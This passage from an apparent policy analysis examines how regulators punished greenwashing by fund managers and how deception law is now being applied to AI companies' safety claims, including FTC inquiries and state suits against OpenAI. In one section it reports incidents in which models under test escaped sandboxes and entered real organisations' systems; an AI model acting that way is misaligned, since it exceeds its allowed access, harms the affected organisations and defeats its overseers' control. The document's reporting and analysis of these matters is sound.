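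Mercer got into trouble for making an absolute promise. A video on its website said the options "will not invest in" the excluded industries, but its rules allowed companies that earned only a little from those industries. According to ASIC (2024), Australia's financial markets regulator, the options together invested in up to 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol companies and 19 gambling companies. Many of the stakes were worth only tens or hundreds of dollars. Another document on the same website said that compliance with the exclusions "will be encouraged but cannot be guaranteed", but Mercer and ASIC agreed that this did not qualify the promise.

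In a press release and a manager's interviews, Vanguard implied that it screened every bond in the fund, but its prospectuses claimed this only for bonds issued by companies. The judge accepted Vanguard's reading of the prospectuses, but they were still inaccurate because the screening missed about 6% of company bonds by value. He found the broader claims reckless because the manager who gave the interviews knew that the screening had limits.

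Active Super fought its case, partly by disputing what counted as investing. It had said there was "No way" it would invest in gambling or tobacco, but argued that this did not cover shares held through pooled funds. The judge replied that "no ordinary reasonable consumer would draw" that distinction, according to ASIC (2024). But ASIC lost on some points, including its complaint about companies that make tobacco packaging. The judge also criticised ASIC for scattering its allegations across several documents, which made it hard to tell which sentences ASIC considered false.

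Active Super was the only one of these defendants to contest everything. Mercer admitted the breaches, DWS settled twice, and Vanguard disputed a single issue and won it. The cases show that regulators can punish a clear contradiction between a company's claims and its records, but they are weaker evidence about claims that a well-funded company would defend in court.

### How the contradictions came to light

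DWS's former sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler, made the allegations public in August 2021, according to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Asset Management Unit Pays €25M Greenwashing Fine* (2025). The following May, about 50 officials raided the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank (Hetzner, 2022). The German fine came almost three years after the raids.

Campaigners used only public documents to catch Mercer. For *Is your super fund's 'sustainable' option invested in companies expanding the fossil fuel industry?* (2022), the group Market Forces compared pension funds' published holdings with its own list of 180 companies with large fossil fuel expansion plans. It found that these companies made up 7.45% of the listed shares in one Mercer option, and asked ASIC to investigate. On the day the group published, Mercer moved to delete the words about fossil fuels from one web page, but it left its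 false claims about alcohol and gambling there for another seven months.

Studies of investors' choices miss this use of disclosure. Hardly any customers need to read a list of holdings if one campaign group does. But Market Forces had to leave three funds' options out of its comparison because the funds had not published a full list. Compulsory disclosure prevents the least open funds from escaping comparison in this way.

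In August 2018, the month Vanguard's fund opened, the Responsible Investment Association Australasia, which certifies ethical funds, told the company that its screens covered only 15% to 16% of the fund and that the prospectus did not accurately describe them. A Vanguard analyst replied that the screens covered 48%. By February 2021 they covered about 26%. The sales material stayed in use for two and a half years, until Vanguard's head of risk learned of the errors and the company reported itself to ASIC. The certifier told only the company about the problem, so its finding did not protect the public.

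ASIC built the Active Super case from documents it obtained in a 2023 investigation. AI companies publish nothing as easy to check as a list of shareholdings, so cases against them will probably depend more on employees and on regulators with the power to demand documents.

### Whether the fines outweigh the gains

Australian judges set these penalties mainly to deter the company and others like it. Whether a fine deters them depends on what the false claim was worth. In the earlier arithmetic, a false claim gains the company *p* and costs it *F* with probability *q*. For a company that would otherwise say nothing, the claim is unprofitable if *q* is greater than *p*/*F*.

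Vanguard's fund earned about A$1.03m in revenue from its launch to the end of 2020, and ran at a loss throughout. Even if all of that revenue came from the false claims, a fine of A$12.9m would make the claims unprofitable if the chance of exposure was above 8%. This calculation leaves out the value of future fees and a better reputation, as well as any credit for cooperation, which a company that hid the problem would not get.

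The incentive is weaker when the claim covers a whole business. The DWS products in the American case held about $70bn at the end of 2021, so the $19m penalty was less than three cents for every $100. Suppose ESG marketing attracted or kept just 1% of that money for three years, at an annual fee of 0.5%. DWS would have earned $10.5m from it, and the claims would have been unprofitable only if the chance of exposure exceeded 55%. The $25m penalty that newspapers often report includes $6m for a separate failure to guard against money laundering, as the SEC explains in *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023).

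Minor cases cost much less. Vanguard paid A$39,960 over inaccurate statements about tobacco in another fund, under notices that did not require it to admit liability.

Companies also can't easily predict the size of a fine. Australian law counts a breach each time a potential investor views a false statement, so Vanguard's theoretical maximum fine ran into billions of dollars. The judge called that maximum "practically meaningless". ASIC asked for A$21.6m and Vanguard suggested A$9m to A$11.25m.

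Warnings without fines seem to have achieved little. ASIC published guidance on avoiding greenwashing in June 2022, but Mercer's false claims continued until the following March. The judge in the Active Super case criticised the fund for about two and a half years of misconduct, the causes of which "were never explained", according to ASIC's *Active Super ordered to pay $10.5 million penalty* (2025).

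### Banning vague words instead

Proving what a word meant to an ordinary reader takes time, and a word as vague as "green" may not mean anything definite enough to be false. The EU's Directive 2024/825, which has applied to companies since September 2026, avoids these problems by restricting the use of such words. A company may not make a generic environmental claim to consumers unless it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance", for example by meeting the standard for the EU's official ecolabel. Otherwise it must explain the claim clearly in the same place. In the directive's example, "climate-friendly packaging" is a generic claim, while a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific.

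Other provisions ban sustainability labels unless a public authority set them up or a certification scheme supports them. Companies also may not present an improvement to one part of a product as if it covered the whole, or use purchased offsets to justify calling a product carbon neutral. Claims about future environmental performance require a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must regularly check the company's progress and publish the findings.

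This makes enforcement much easier, because an inspector who finds "eco-friendly" on a bottle only has to look for the explanation or the qualifying certificate. But proving that a specific claim is false still takes evidence. Companies may also switch to words that the authorities have not yet treated as generic, as funds did when they replaced "ESG" with "Screened". The ban has applied for only ten weeks, too short a time to judge its effect.

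The rule on future claims would suit AI safety best. A developer could still promise to test its next model for dangerous abilities, but it would have to publish the tests and dates and let someone independent report on whether it kept to them. A ban on unexplained uses of "safe" would help less. It would push companies towards statements such as "refused 97% of harmful requests in this test", which outsiders can check, though the test may be poor.

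### Checking claims before companies make them

The proposed Green Claims Directive would have gone further by requiring companies to support explicit environmental claims with evidence and have an independent verifier approve them before using them in marketing. The Commission presented the directive in March 2023, but on 20 June 2025, just before the last round of negotiations, it announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal because of the administrative burden (Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk, 2026, *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy*).

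Advance checks stop false claims from reaching anyone, whereas DWS's clients had been reading its claims for years before anyone fined it. But every honest company has to pay for a check too. That is a serious objection for millions of small businesses selling soap and T-shirts, but a much weaker one for the most powerful AI models, because only a few large companies make them and one false assurance could do great damage. A regulator could require advance approval for a short list of claims about those models and leave the rest to the courts.

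Dutordoir and colleagues also measured how investors reacted to the proposed law, using the share prices of 2,885 companies on six dates between March 2023 and June 2024 when news made it more likely to pass. On average, prices did not react. Within a smaller sample of 1,524 companies, those previously caught greenwashing did better than the others. The researchers suggest that investors expected the law to make these companies' future claims more believable. Investors may also have doubted that the law would be strict.

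On average, share prices didn't react to the withdrawal either, although shares in heavily indebted companies rose relative to others, perhaps because investors were relieved that these companies would avoid the costs. These results suggest that shareholders did not expect the law to be very expensive for listed companies. They don't show what it would have cost small firms, which were central to the argument about burden, or how many false claims it would have prevented.

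### Whether shareholders punish greenwashing

Fines are only part of what a company stands to lose. *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 296 public allegations against 128 large European companies from 2018 to 2023. The researchers used the 100 trading days before each allegation to predict how the company's shares would move with the market, then subtracted the predicted return from the actual return. If a share falls 2% on a day when the model predicts a fall of 1.5%, the "abnormal" return is −0.5%. They added up these daily figures to get the total reaction.

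Over the first 11 trading days, the average reaction was +0.7%, not distinguishable from zero. One company's shares outperformed the prediction by more than 120 percentage points, so the median of −0.6% better reflects the typical case. Over 61 days, the average was −0.7%.

In the first 11 days, returns were about 4.8 percentage points lower for companies with less than €5bn in assets than for larger ones, and about 4 points lower for allegations about compliance than for allegations about operations. The smaller companies and the compliance allegations each account for only about 20 cases. Coverage in general news media was also associated with lower returns, but that effect soon faded. Losses were not detectably larger in cases that four raters judged more serious, though one would expect them to be if shareholders were punishing dishonesty itself.

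Allegations may still cost companies money. The results varied so widely that the true average over 11 days could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5% to +1.9%. For a company worth €10bn, a 0.5% loss is €50m, twice what DWS paid in Germany, so the study can't rule out an average loss larger than any fine in the table above. But it does show that companies can't predict whether an allegation will lead to a loss, which makes the possible loss a poor deterrent.

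### When companies stop talking

A company can also respond to stricter rules by saying less about environmental work it has done, which is known as greenhushing. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, a firm that sells carbon credits and climate advice, about a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. The survey doesn't establish that fear of penalties caused this silence, and some companies may have seen no commercial benefit in talking.

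Canada offers more direct evidence. In June 2024, Parliament amended the Competition Act to require companies to support environmental claims about their products with proper tests. Claims about a business or its activities needed "adequate and proper substantiation in accordance with internationally recognized methodology". The company had to prove that it had this support, and could face a penalty of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. From June 2025, private groups could ask a tribunal for permission to bring cases.

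The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website and social media as the law passed, blaming uncertainty about how the authorities would apply the new rules. The removed material included promotion of a plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050, which relied on a large carbon capture project that the companies had not made a final decision to build. The public probably lost little reliable information from this. It lost more in April 2025, when Royal Bank of Canada declined to publish a comparison of its financing for low-carbon energy and fossil fuels, citing the same law. Investors had wanted the comparison so they could check the bank's claims.

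The Canadian government then proposed to weaken the provisions in its November 2025 budget, saying they were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse environmental work. It would remove the requirement for an internationally recognised methodology and stop private groups from using the new provisions, while keeping the basic duty to have evidence. Companies found the methodology requirement hardest to interpret, because for many claims nobody could say which method would qualify.

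A count of deleted web pages can't settle whether such a law does more good than harm, because deleted true claims and deleted false ones count the same. To find out, a researcher could take random samples of deleted and kept claims from archived copies and have reviewers check them against the evidence available at the time. If the deleted claims were false much more often than the kept ones, the law would have removed mostly the claims it should have.

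The risk of silencing honest companies depends on how often they expect the authorities to get it wrong. Suppose a company has already done the work. It gains *p* by saying so, spends *s* on gathering evidence, and sees a chance *e* that a court will wrongly find the claim misleading. It will speak only if *p* is greater than *s* + *eF*. The fine that deters false claims without silencing true ones therefore has to lie between

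*p*/*q* and (*p* − *s*)/*e*

If a claim is worth €1m to a company, the evidence for it costs €200,000, and the authorities punish 30% of false claims and 5% of true ones, any fine between €3.3m and €16m deters false claims without deterring true ones. If the law is so vague that the authorities also punish 30% of true claims, honest companies stop making claims once the fine passes €2.7m, while dishonest ones continue until it reaches €3.3m, so no fine can deter only false claims. Raising penalties then makes things worse, and the remedy is to say more clearly what evidence is enough.

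Silence could be more dangerous in AI safety than in packaging. A developer that publishes a worrying test result gives other companies, users and governments a chance to react. But if it fears that any statement about safety could later be used against it, it may publish only what the law requires. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring companies to disclose the most important test results, and by protecting those that report a result accurately along with its uncertainty. It can reserve heavy fines for companies whose own records contradict their public statements.

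## How deception law is being applied to AI safety claims

American regulators have begun to compare AI companies' public statements with the companies' own records, which they can do under existing consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main national agency for consumer protection, enforces it against sellers of almost anything. Most states have a similar law.

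### What Section 5 requires

Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to mislead.
2. The person it would mislead is a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. But the third condition, that a claim be likely to affect consumers' choices, excludes some of the claims that most worry critics of safetywashing. A parent may well choose a chatbot because its maker calls it safe for teenagers, but few people choose one because its maker promises to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling future AI systems. Such a promise might still impress lawmakers, investors and job applicants. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap by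 banning false statements about catastrophic risk.

The FTC also requires substantiation, which means a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that guesses correctly has still broken the rule. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. If an advertisement mentions particular evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that evidence.

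This rule partly answers the objection that nobody can measure AI safety. The lack of a good test helps a company when a regulator has to prove that its claim is false, but counts against the company when it has to show that it had adequate evidence. A developer that can't support the statement "our model will never act against its users" should not make it.

Unfairness is a separate offence that doesn't depend on any statement. The FTC must show that a practice does consumers substantial harm, or probably will, and that they have no reasonable way to avoid it. The practice's benefits, including any to competition, must also be too small to make up for the harm. Brinsa (2026) points out in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that general anxiety about advanced AI would not qualify, but a significant risk of concrete harm can.

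The FTC has already used Section 5 against smaller AI companies. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision of claiming without sufficient evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. Both companies settled without paying a fine.

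That is normal, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation. In the earlier arithmetic, *F* for a first federal offence is therefore mainly legal costs, bad publicity and the restrictions in the order.

### Sales talk and testable claims

Companies may engage in what lawyers call puffery, which is praising their products in terms so vague that no reasonable customer would rely on them. According to Brinsa, words such as "sandboxed" and "aligned" can be harmless in one context and a testable product claim in another. Courts have hardly begun to rule on these words, so the table below applies the general rules to typical statements.

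| Statement | Probable treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Sales talk | It describes an attitude, which no measurement would contradict |
| "Our model is safe" | Depends on the context | It could mean almost anything until the company names a use or an audience |
| "Safe for teenagers" | Testable | Parents will assume that the company has checked how the model treats teenagers |
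| "Our model is aligned" | Mostly sales talk | Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment |
| "It did better than our last model on our alignment tests" | Testable | The company's test records show which model did better |
| "Our agents run in a sandbox" | Testable | An engineer can check whether the agents have a way out |
| "We tested the model before release" | Testable | Dated records show what the company tested and when |
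| "It refuses 97% of harmful requests" | Testable | It is a measurement, so the company needs data and a definition |

American courts have often dismissed investors' suits over statements like the first. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a health insurer's general statements about its integrity were too vague for investors to rely on. Consumer cases are less predictable because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives. If a company repeats that it cares about safety beside a picture of a child doing homework, parents may reasonably conclude that the product is safe for children.

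A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, and events in 2026 show why its exact meaning matters. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The following month, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in other states complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was actually secure or isolated.

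In tests Anthropic ran with an outside partner, the instructions to its model Claude stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But Brinsa reports that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the open internet, and that three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic had each advertised a product that "runs in a sandbox". OpenAI's sandbox existed but had a flaw. A business customer who knows that all software has flaws might take "sandbox" to mean that the engineers had isolated the system, not that nothing could ever get out, and OpenAI's claim would then be true. Anthropic's machines had no such isolation, so its claim would be false on either reading, and a simple connection test would have shown this. But instructions to a model aren't advertising, and neither incident proves that a company deceived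 its customers.

The claim "We tested the model before release" is easy to check, but it can be true and still mislead. A reasonable reader will assume that the company tested the version it released and found nothing alarming. If the tests revealed a serious danger and the company released the model anyway without mentioning it, the omission could be deceptive.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't have prompted it.

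On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. According to an unnamed source cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered records on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and documents on privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC would later send demands to outside AI organisations and planned to make senior executives testify. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed only that the agency wanted information about possible consumer-protection violations.

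Asking for marketing and incident records together makes sense because an investigator can then compare the date of each assurance with the date the company learned of a problem. The SEC built its case against DWS on a similar comparison. But the FTC has not accused either company of anything, or said whether it is considering a case about deception, unfairness or both.

The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also suspects AI companies of exaggerating AI's dangers. He has said they are trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would form a "moat" against smaller competitors. Section 5 is poorly suited to policing such exaggeration, because it would be aimed at voters and lawmakers, and American law strongly protects lobbying.

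### What the states accuse OpenAI of saying

State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten-count case also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, according to PPC Land (2026).

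Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. They were Arizona and seven states with Republican attorneys general: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

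The statements these states object to vary in precision. The table lists the main ones with the facts that the states say contradict them. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | States | What they say is true |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is safe, including for teenagers | Arkansas, Florida, Iowa and Nebraska, among others | It has encouraged suicide, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence |
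| Safety comes first, or is a core part of the company's mission | Nebraska and Florida | OpenAI put profit ahead of safety |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | Florida and the October group | OpenAI undermined its own safety work |
| ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks | Florida | It often gives false or inaccurate answers |

Nebraska alleges that the public was led to see ChatGPT as a safe tool "that puts safety first", according to the state's announcement in KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). The statements listed in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) include OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", which would probably be sales talk on its own. Florida's case is stronger where it combines such language with the company's assurances to parents.

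Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024, one week of safety evaluation instead of the months the model needed, so that it could launch a day before Google's competing model. It also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Whether a week was "adequate" is a matter of judgement, but if OpenAI had publicly promised eight weeks, a court could simply compare that promise with the time spent on testing.

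Florida is much surer of what OpenAI said than of what happened inside the company. It makes its allegations about public statements "upon personal knowledge" and the rest "upon information and belief", meaning that it expects to prove them later. Much of what it alleges about events inside the company comes from a *New Yorker* article, interviews with former employees and other people's lawsuits. The greenwashing regulators who won their cases had the companies' own records, and Florida will need OpenAI's test logs and internal messages to be in the same position.

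Replying to the October suits, OpenAI said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all of the incidents in the suits may predate that version.

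Later improvements could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do, but they wouldn't make earlier statements true. The reply also contains a new safety claim. "Industry-leading" may be sales talk, but whether other products lack the same protections is a matter of fact. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, had said the week before that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

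### What the states want

The possible fines are much larger than the FTC's. Florida law allows up to $10,000 for each violation if the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10bn. A judge would be unlikely to impose a fine near that size, as with Vanguard's theoretical maximum in Australia. But states can extract large settlements from technology companies. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18bn to settle child-safety claims by nearly every state.

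Some of the proposed orders go beyond correcting advertisements. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants the court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until independent monitors find the company's safeguards effective. The state also wants the court to forbid self-improving models unless OpenAI first shows that they will follow human values.

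A court could appoint monitors and give them a list of safeguards to inspect. It would have much more trouble making a model's release conditional on proof that it will act in line with human values, because nobody has a test that shows this. A judge can find that a company lacked evidence for a safety claim without knowing what would make an AI system safe, but would need that knowledge to write a workable release condition. This is a good reason to keep deception cases focused on what companies said and leave release conditions to legislators and specialist regulators.

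### Pieces Technologies and the measured claim

A small Texas case from September 2024 is the best model so far for policing a precise safety claim. At least four large Texas hospitals used AI software from Pieces Technologies to summarise patients' records for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine.

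The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what Pieces counted. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries, and a busy hospital could see such an error every few days. A company can also lower its rate by counting fewer errors as "severe".

Even with fixed definitions, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 cases without finding a severe error to support such a low rate under the earlier 3/*n* rule. Its reviewers would also have to be good enough to notice a severe error if there were one.

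Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must either clearly explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. The terms last five years.

Texas required only that buyers be able to understand the error rate and decide for themselves whether it was acceptable in a hospital, so the state never had to set an acceptable rate itself. The same rule would work for a claim that a model "refuses 97% of harmful requests". The developer would have to state who wrote the requests, how many there were, who judged the answers and which version of the model gave them. An expert could then see what was wrong with a poor test, though the rule would not prevent a developer from running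 one.

The Pieces case is weak evidence about deterrence, since the company paid nothing and no court ruled on the figure. It also concerned hospitals, which can employ people to read a definition. Parents choosing a chatbot would need the same information in a much simpler form.

The SEC's "AI washing" cases concern claims about capability, not safety. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges of exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had claimed to eliminate human order-taking when most orders still needed human help. These cases were simpler than most safety cases will be, because the SEC only had to find out whether the software existed and worked as claimed.

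### When a company changes its promise

A promise tells people what a company intends to do. Breaking it is not automatically deceptive, because plans can change honestly, but it can become so depending on when and how the company changes course:

- If the company never meant to keep the promise, or had no basis for thinking that it could, the statement misled people from the start.
- If the company stops keeping the promise but leaves it on its website, the statement becomes misleading on the day the practice changes.
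- If the company announces the change before acting on it, the old statement doesn't become false in retrospect. Customers who relied on it may still have a complaint.

In 2004, the FTC dealt with such a complaint against Gateway Learning, a seller of children's reading lessons. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, but it later changed its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC called it unfair to apply the new policy to the old data. By analogy, a developer can more easily relax its safety rules for future models than for a model that customers have already paid for on the old terms.

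Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the most prominent test of these distinctions. The original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The 2026 version dropped this general commitment and separated the precautions Anthropic would take whatever its competitors did from those it thought the whole industry should take.

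Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that a single company probably could not implement the strongest security measures without government help, and that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training models while its competitors continued.

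Critics reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that a promise to pause is only worth something if it holds when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. In the meantime, the promise also helped Anthropic present itself as the careful developer to customers, employees and legislators. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that set off an alarm.

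Anthropic's legal position is fairly strong. It published the new version and explained it, and the old one had allowed for amendments. In a 2024 version, it warned that it might lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. To show deception, a regulator would probably need internal records from 2023 showing that the company didn't expect to keep its promise to pause. The outcome would be different if Anthropic's sales staff were still telling customers that it would pause.

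This does not answer the critics' complaint that Anthropic got lasting credit for a promise it could withdraw. Deception law can do little about that, but a regulator could require companies to state beside each promise how long it will last and under what conditions they may change it, so that readers would know how much credit to give.

Whether OpenAI broke its pledge on computing power depends on the pledge's exact wording. Florida cites reports that the team working on controlling very powerful AI received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%, mostly on its oldest machines. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement promised 20% of the computing power it had secured *to date*, spread over four years. A low figure in the first year would not by itself break that promise, although OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year.

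Florida includes this story in its account of the facts but not in the list of deceptive statements in its main deception count. It doesn't explain why, but materiality is a likely reason, since it would be hard to show that the pledge led anyone in Florida to use ChatGPT. The pledge may be the most precise safety claim in the complaint, but consumer law is badly suited to enforcing it.

### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

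*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies that had signed eight commitments under President Biden. It used a detailed marking scheme for each commitment and gave points for what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

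A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could have excellent security and still score zero, especially since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The study therefore measures how far outsiders can confirm that companies kept their promises, and its security scores probably understate how far they did. On other commitments the scores may be too high, because a company can earn points for announcing something it does badly.

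A promise with a deadline is easier to score. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Only 12 of the 20 had published one when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025, which anyone could check without scoring criteria. But a company could keep this promise by publishing a very weak framework, and most of the 12 received poor scores.

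### Whether lawsuits will make companies publish less

Developers who read Florida's complaint could conclude that disclosing risks is dangerous. To show that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's risks, Florida quotes the company's 2023 technical report, which warned that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes. It also quotes a 2025 blog post in which OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Outsiders want more disclosures like these. Evaluators may become more cautious too, now that the FTC plans to ask METR for information.

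Nike went through something similar after an activist sued it under California's consumer laws over its replies to critics of its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, and Nike held back its next corporate responsibility report. It settled for $1.5m in 2003, before any court had decided whether its statements were false, and resumed full reporting in 2005 with a list of more than 700 factories that outsiders could check. By then, California voters had barred such suits by people who had lost nothing, which may have made it easier for Nike to resume reporting.

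AI companies have so far continued to disclose some safety problems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks after Florida sued, and in September it said it would halt the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor safety results. This is only mildly reassuring, because a break-in at another company is hard to hide, and Walker reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were also investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which had not been public before.

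The effect on what companies disclose probably depends on the type of legal claim. Under deception law alone, a company can protect itself by publishing a bad test result and dropping the word "safe", which would leave the public better informed. But Florida is also suing for negligence, and in a negligence case a published warning can help prove that the company knew of a danger and failed to act. Refusing to look for dangers wouldn't fully protect the company, because "should have known" is enough for a fine under Florida's consumer law, but the company may still choose to put less in writing.

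Aviation law offers one way to reduce this risk. Congress has barred people who sue over a plane crash from using the accident board's official report as evidence, although they can still use the facts its investigators gathered. Lawmakers could give similar protection to the incident reports that AI developers file with regulators. People harmed by a model would lose a convenient piece of evidence but could still obtain the underlying records, and the developer's advertisements would not be protected.

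## A trial taxonomy of AI safety activities

OpenAI's pledge on computing power was hard to enforce partly because nobody had defined what counted towards it. A taxonomy of safety activities could supply such a definition. Companies often make claims about the share of their resources they devote to safety, and a taxonomy would make those claims much easier to check.

### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

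The pledge ran for four years and covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, a new Superalignment team would do much of the work, but the company expected "many teams to contribute". Work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer did not count toward the pledge.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, so the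 company's side is missing.

One source said nobody ever gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 computing power in each of the four years, a twentieth in each year, or very little until the last year.

The difference matters a great deal because OpenAI was growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that the company's computing power was equal to 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had "secured", the two steadier readings work out as follows:

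| Reading of the pledge | H100 chips set aside | Share of 2023 total | Share of 2024 total | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth in each year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| A twentieth in each year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise on the more generous reading and still devoted only about 1% of its 2025 computing power to the problem. On the less generous reading, the 1% to 2% that Florida's complaint cites might have been enough to keep it in 2024. The true amounts could be higher, since "secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. But most people who read "20%" in 2023 probably imagined a fifth of the company's efforts, and none of these readings would have required that for long.

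### The call for a third of research budgets

The day before Kahn's article appeared, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which proposed a much larger share. The paper, first circulated in October 2023, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and one of its 25 authors, said a third "should be the minimum" (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024).

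Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that making models larger would probably not solve the outstanding problems by itself, so dedicated work needed funding. Their broad list of such work includes overseeing models that can deceive their testers, understanding how models reach decisions, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending society against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

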